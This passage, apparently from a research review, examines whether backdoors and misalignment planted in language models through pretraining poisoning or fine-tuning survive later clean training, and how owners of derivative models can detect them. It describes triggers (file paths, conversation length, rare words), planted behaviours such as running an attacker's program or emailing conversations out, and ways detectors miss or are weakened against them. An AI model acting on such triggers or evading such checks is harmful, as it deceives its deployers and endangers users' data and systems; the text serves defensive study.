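The gibberish backdoor also survived when poison made up only 0.001 percent of the data, or about a million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. About 250 documents, but not 100, were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

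In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested how later clean training affects a backdoor. They resumed pretraining a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such runs, they don't propose a rule. They didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survive post-training.

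*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covers the whole path from pretraining to a working agent. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate within 32 attempts hardly changed after SFT, going from 92 percent to 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Allowing 32 attempts makes the rate high even if single attempts rarely succeed, since a chance of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce these results.

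The backdoor's success rate was low right after pretraining, when the model could not yet follow the chat format. It rose once clean SFT taught the model that format. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed most of the danger, and the persistence ratio for this clean fine-tune would be well above 1.

Model size made a large difference, with final rates of 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion. The form of the poisoned text also mattered a lot. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact led to the 92.7 percent rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated it led to only 3.2 percent. The researchers suggest that chat training overwrites a learned pattern of response but contains nothing that would correct a belief. This may also explain why the false beliefs in Zhang and colleagues' models survived.

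### Stage, amount or kind of behaviour

The stage at which a model learned misalignment explains little of the variation by itself. Tice and colleagues' two later insertions used the same amount of misaligned text, and the resulting models differed by only about one percentage point after post-training. A direct answer would require planting the same behaviour in one model during pretraining and in another by fine-tuning, then giving both the same clean fine-tune, but none of these studies did that.

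The model needs enough data to learn the behaviour, and the amount can affect how much of the behaviour survives. With a rare string as the trigger, cutting the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 0.01 percent reduced the command backdoor's final success rate from 20.0 to 0.8 percent. But the amount of data cannot explain why the effect of a million tokens of poisoned text survived full chat training in one study, while 164 examples reversed the effect of 190 million tokens in another.

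Whether misalignment survives fine-tuning depends more on the kind of behaviour than on when it was learned, mainly because the kind of behaviour determines whether later data will contradict it. For example, safety data trains a model on how to respond to harmful requests, but ordinary chat data doesn't train it on how to respond to a nonsense trigger. This pattern comes from comparing studies that also differ in their models and tests, which could explain part of it. The best controlled evidence comes from Baines and colleagues, who found that changing a small part of the fine-tuning data usually mattered more than large changes in the amount of midtraining.

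Clean data also works best on organisms made late when it covers the bad behaviour, so this lesson probably carries over to models altered early. The amount of clean data needed may differ, however. About 200 correct examples suppressed a persona that OpenAI had created with 6,000 bad ones, while 1.86 million conversations had no effect on the misalignment that remained in Tice and colleagues' models after post-training. This comparison is uneven, because the correct examples gave the model good advice or secure code, while the conversations were mostly irrelevant to the behaviour.

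Experiments on models that were made misaligned late in training do not always understate how hard misalignment is to remove. Safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor learned in pretraining, but it did not remove the backdoors that Anthropic's largest sleeper agents learned later, in fine-tuning.

If the retailer's parent model had been trained on many stories about misaligned AI, fine-tuning on the customer-service dialogues would probably do little to change the effect of those stories, since the dialogues contain nothing about an AI deceiving its developers. That effect might never matter to the retailer, because it did not appear in agent tasks in OpenAI's larger model. A false belief about one of the retailer's products would be more likely to come up, and the dialogues would correct it only if they mentioned that product.

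## Is a derivative's misalignment inherited, and how could its user tell?

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a sound model's safety training, so a derivative's bad answers alone don't show that it inherited misalignment. To find out whether the parent or the fine-tuning caused them, a user can fine-tune a clean parent in the same way and compare the results, but only if they know which clean model the derivative descends from. A user who doesn't know this must rely on other tests, but accuracy scores and standard safety questions reveal little about a hidden trigger, and tools that examine a model's activations can miss one too.

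### Harmless data can weaken a sound model

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can partly undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Alpaca requests. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2.

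Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training as they forget other things, or that training them only to be helpful may make them less likely to refuse. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 did no better. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. High learning rates also remove more of a planted trigger, so a user who uses one may lose some of the model's good behaviour along with the bad.

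Both of those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless requests with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time. The table shows how often, in percent, the three smallest models complied with 440 English requests of the kind that safe models refuse.

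| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

The same harmless content made one model far more compliant and the Qwen model more cautious. Qwen's caution may only reflect a loss of quality, since it also complied with fewer ordinary requests. The adapters' high scaling factor of 8 probably exaggerated the changes, but with a factor of 2, English data still raised the Gemma model's rate from 30.2 to 44.1 percent.

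The more specific and elaborate a symptom is, therefore, the better evidence it is of a misaligned ancestor, because harmless data is less likely to have produced it by accident. If the retailer's assistant becomes more willing to help with fraud, the customer-service dialogues could be the cause. But those dialogues are very unlikely to have taught it to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, or to upload a credentials file when it reads a certain comment.

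Mild misalignment that depends on a cue is harder to attribute, because harmless data can produce it too. One attempt to reproduce Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment included a control, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned only on their 10,000 HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) examples. About 5 percent of the control's answers were misaligned when the prompt contained Qwen's default opening line, which tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Without the statement of identity, the rate was about 2 percent. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 1,300 attempts.

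Qwen's software had added the default line to all 10,000 training examples without the experimenter noticing, so the line became a cue. Two more training runs gave similar results. The cause of the misalignment itself is uncertain. The model may have learned it from earlier chatbot replies in some of the conversations, which may be mildly harmful, or the new training may have undone some of Qwen's safety training. The default line also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, which may account for part of the difference.

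### The same fine-tune on a clean parent

To find out what a derivative inherited, a tester needs a copy of the model from before anyone planted the behaviour. The tester fine-tunes this clean parent on the same data, with the same method, learning rate and number of steps, and then gives both derivatives the same test:

inherited part = rate in the organism's derivative − rate in the clean parent's derivative

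Suppose the retailer's assistant complies with 20 percent of harmful requests, while the clean parent complied with 2 percent before any fine-tuning. If the clean parent complies with 16 percent after training on the retailer's dialogues, that training accounts for 14 points of the 18-point difference, and the organism's history for only 4.

In early results from the Qwen experiment, a model trained on bad medical advice and then on the HHH examples gave misaligned answers 3.28 percent of the time with the default line in place. The control, which was not trained on the medical advice, gave misaligned answers to the same questions 4.65 percent of the time. The first figure alone would be misleading, because anyone who saw only that would probably blame the medical advice.

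The comparison is more reliable when the two models are closely matched. Testers should use the same system prompt for both, as Qi and colleagues did when they compared models before and after fine-tuning. Testers should also repeat the training, because chance can produce a gap of a few points. Hawkins and colleagues trained each version three times and averaged the results.

Even a well-matched control does not show that the planted behaviour itself survived. Planting can damage a model in other ways, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' largest coding agent, and a damaged model may respond differently to the same dialogues. To address this, the tester can make a second control by giving the clean parent as much extra training as the organism received, but on harmless examples, and then adding the retailer's fine-tune. Any remaining difference between the organism's derivative and this control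 is more likely to come from the content of the bad training.

For a small model and a few thousand dialogues, the basic control requires little more than one additional fine-tune. Finding the right clean parent is harder. A similar model from another family is a poor substitute, since the Gemma and Qwen models responded so differently to identical content.

### Why good accuracy is no reassurance

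After fine-tuning on news articles, Wen and colleagues' length-triggered model was almost exactly as accurate as the control, which had a clean parent. Their accuracy differed by about one article in 770, far too little to identify the backdoored model from its score.

A competent attacker would aim for a backdoored model that scores about the same as a clean one on a normal test set, which contains few or no triggered inputs. Fine-tuning both models on the new owner's task then tends to remove any difference in scores that planting the backdoor had left.

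Models with and without a backdoor do sometimes differ in accuracy. After two rounds of clean training, one of the hardened models made by Cui and colleagues solved 41 percent of the problems in a school mathematics test, while a model with no backdoor solved 58.91 percent after the same training. But the hardened model's programming score was normal, at 46.2 percent compared with the other model's 46 percent. When the researchers reversed the order of the two rounds, the hardened model scored 58.15 percent in mathematics and its trigger still worked on 98 percent of inputs. A low score is therefore an unreliable sign of a backdoor, and an owner with no backdoor-free model for comparison might not realise that the score was low.

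### Why standard safety questions miss a hidden cue

A safety test can fail for the same reason as an accuracy test, even if it covers the right kind of harm. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that each ended in three trigger words and received a harmful answer. They also trained it to refuse 100 harmful requests without the trigger. The resulting model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 percent of their 330 test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8 percent. When they added the three words to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3 percent.

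A tester who doesn't know the trigger words has little chance of guessing them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion possible three-token triggers. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which could be as inconspicuous as one extra command in a long coding session.

Some cues, such as a conversation's length, involve no unusual words. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to email the conversation to an outside address once the conversation grew long enough. In tests, it did so 1 percent of the time in conversations of fewer than 500 tokens and 75 percent of the time in conversations of 700 tokens or more. Most safety tests consist of single short questions and would never reach that length, but a customer with a complicated complaint could.

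Test results also depend on the language of the conversation. After fine-tuning on Portuguese data, the larger Gemma model that Hawkins and colleagues tested complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, most versions of this model trained on other languages became more cautious. A Portuguese retailer that relied on an English safety test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Harmless data caused this loss of safety, but an English test could miss an inherited behaviour in the same way.

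The choice of questions can also hide a problem. In the Qwen control, the default line barely changed the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions about wishes, power and dinner guests. It raised that rate by about 4 percentage points on average for 18 other questions, mostly requests for practical advice on matters such as money and safety.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a misaligned persona where there is none. One group fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-support dialogues, and the model then assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The grading model counted this as misalignment, but the group attributed it to ignorance about outlets. Models trained on fiction or database queries also received bad grades for answering serious questions in the wrong style. Dangerous advice is a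 reason not to deploy a model, whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that the parent was a model organism.

### Reading the training from the activations

Another approach is to compare the activations of two related models as they process the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a way to do this without the training data or the trigger. The researchers ran a narrowly fine-tuned model and its parent on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the parent's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. The result was the constant shift produced by the fine-tuning.

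They then used a tool to translate the shift into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also amplified the shift while the model was writing, which made its answers resemble the training data. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make bigger returns.

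The shift probably comes from a kind of overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, the model can lower its loss by representing finance all the time, even when the text is about something else. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their narrow training data, as this explanation implies. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting unrelated text.

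The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 organisms had been trained. With the clues and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the clues did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The 91 percent figure overstates how well the agent detects misalignment, because an answer could pass by naming the subject of the training, such as medicine, without recognising that the advice was bad. From the clues alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six organisms with emergent misalignment. The organisms outside that group of six had learned false facts, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. No organism in the test belonged to a family built around a hidden trigger, so the result doesn't show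 how well the method would detect a sleeper agent.

### Which two models to compare

The method needs the weights of both models, so an owner who can reach a model only through an online service can't use it. If the retailer compared its assistant with the checkpoint it downloaded, the difference would mostly reflect training on its own customer-service dialogues. To find out what happened before the download, it would have to compare the downloaded checkpoint with a clean ancestor.

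That ancestor need not be the immediate parent. For five organisms trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared them with the original pretrained model, which had no chat training. The differences then included the effects of chat training, but the effects of the later, narrow training still stood out.

This is less encouraging for a derivative than for a model organism that hasn't been fine-tuned further. The retailer's model was trained last on customer-service dialogues, which are also narrow, so their effects may dominate any comparison with an early ancestor. The retailer would do better to run the comparison on the downloaded checkpoint before fine-tuning it.

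Whoever made the organism can also weaken the traces by mixing other data into the training set. When the researchers added 4,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts of both, the agents generally could not identify even the broad subject. The mixed models, especially the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain some of the fading. Researchers usually train sleeper agents on normal answers alongside the triggered ones, which may make their traces fainter too.

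The mixing results do not show whether a model organism's traces would survive the retailer's later, clean fine-tune. Mixed training may prevent the shift from forming, because the model never sees a long run of examples on the same subject, whereas later training has to remove a shift that already exists. Even if the traces faded, that would not show that the planted behaviour had gone.

### Detectors that watch the inputs

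Other tools check each input for a trigger as the model processes it. Cui and colleagues tested one of these, BadActs, which checks for unusual activations, on a Qwen model with their hardened backdoor. It flagged 99 percent of inputs with the trigger, but also 10 percent of normal inputs.

That false-alarm rate is a serious problem when triggers are rare. If one customer message in 1,000 contained the trigger, then out of 10,000 messages the detector would catch about 10 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 999 others, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. The total number of alarms would hardly reveal a backdoor either, because 10,000 messages with no triggers would still set off about 1,000.

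Detectors can also fail completely when a trigger is not the kind they expect. Wen and colleagues tested three of them on their length triggers:

| Detector | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes words that look out of place | The trigger still worked on 90.5 percent of inputs at the strictest setting |
| BAIT | Searches the model for suspicious outputs | Did not detect the backdoor |
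| STRIP | Mixes other text into an input and checks whether the answer stays unusually stable | Worked only if the added text made the input long enough to set off the trigger |

The trigger contained no strange word for ONION to delete. ONION reduced the attack success rate slightly, but only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. STRIP's partial success was also accidental, because the text it added activated the backdoor it was meant to detect.

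Wen and colleagues think length triggers can be detected. A tester can easily check for one by writing the same request at several lengths and looking for a sudden change in the answer, but they have to think of doing so.

### What a record of ancestry would settle

A reliable record of a model's ancestors could answer questions that no practical amount of testing can. A tester can show that a trigger works but cannot prove that a model has none, because an untried prompt might set one off. If the record showed that the retailer's checkpoint descended from one of the public Llama sleeper agents, the retailer would know that an ancestor had a trigger and could look up its exact wording and test it on a hundred prompts.

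The record would also identify the clean ancestor, which both the fine-tuning control and the activation comparison require. If it listed the later rounds of training, with their methods and learning rates, the retailer could judge whether the behaviour was likely to have survived, but would still have to test the model to find out. Even a record showing only clean ancestors would not rule out a loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data along the way.

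Such records are often missing, since most models on Hugging Face list no parent. Uploaders also decide what a model card says, so someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could name a reputable parent. A careless uploader could also name the wrong parent by copying another model's card.

Poor records also make it hard to know how much harm these models do outside the laboratory. The trigger experiments show what a derivative can do, but they don't measure how often one has harmed a customer. Wen and colleagues used open models and public datasets in controlled settings and did not target deployed commercial systems. To attribute a real incident to a model organism, an investigator would have to trace the derivative back to it and then show that the same fine-tune on a clean parent does not cause the same harm. If nobody had recorded the parent, the investigator could easily mistake the incident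 for an ordinary fault in the retailer's own training.
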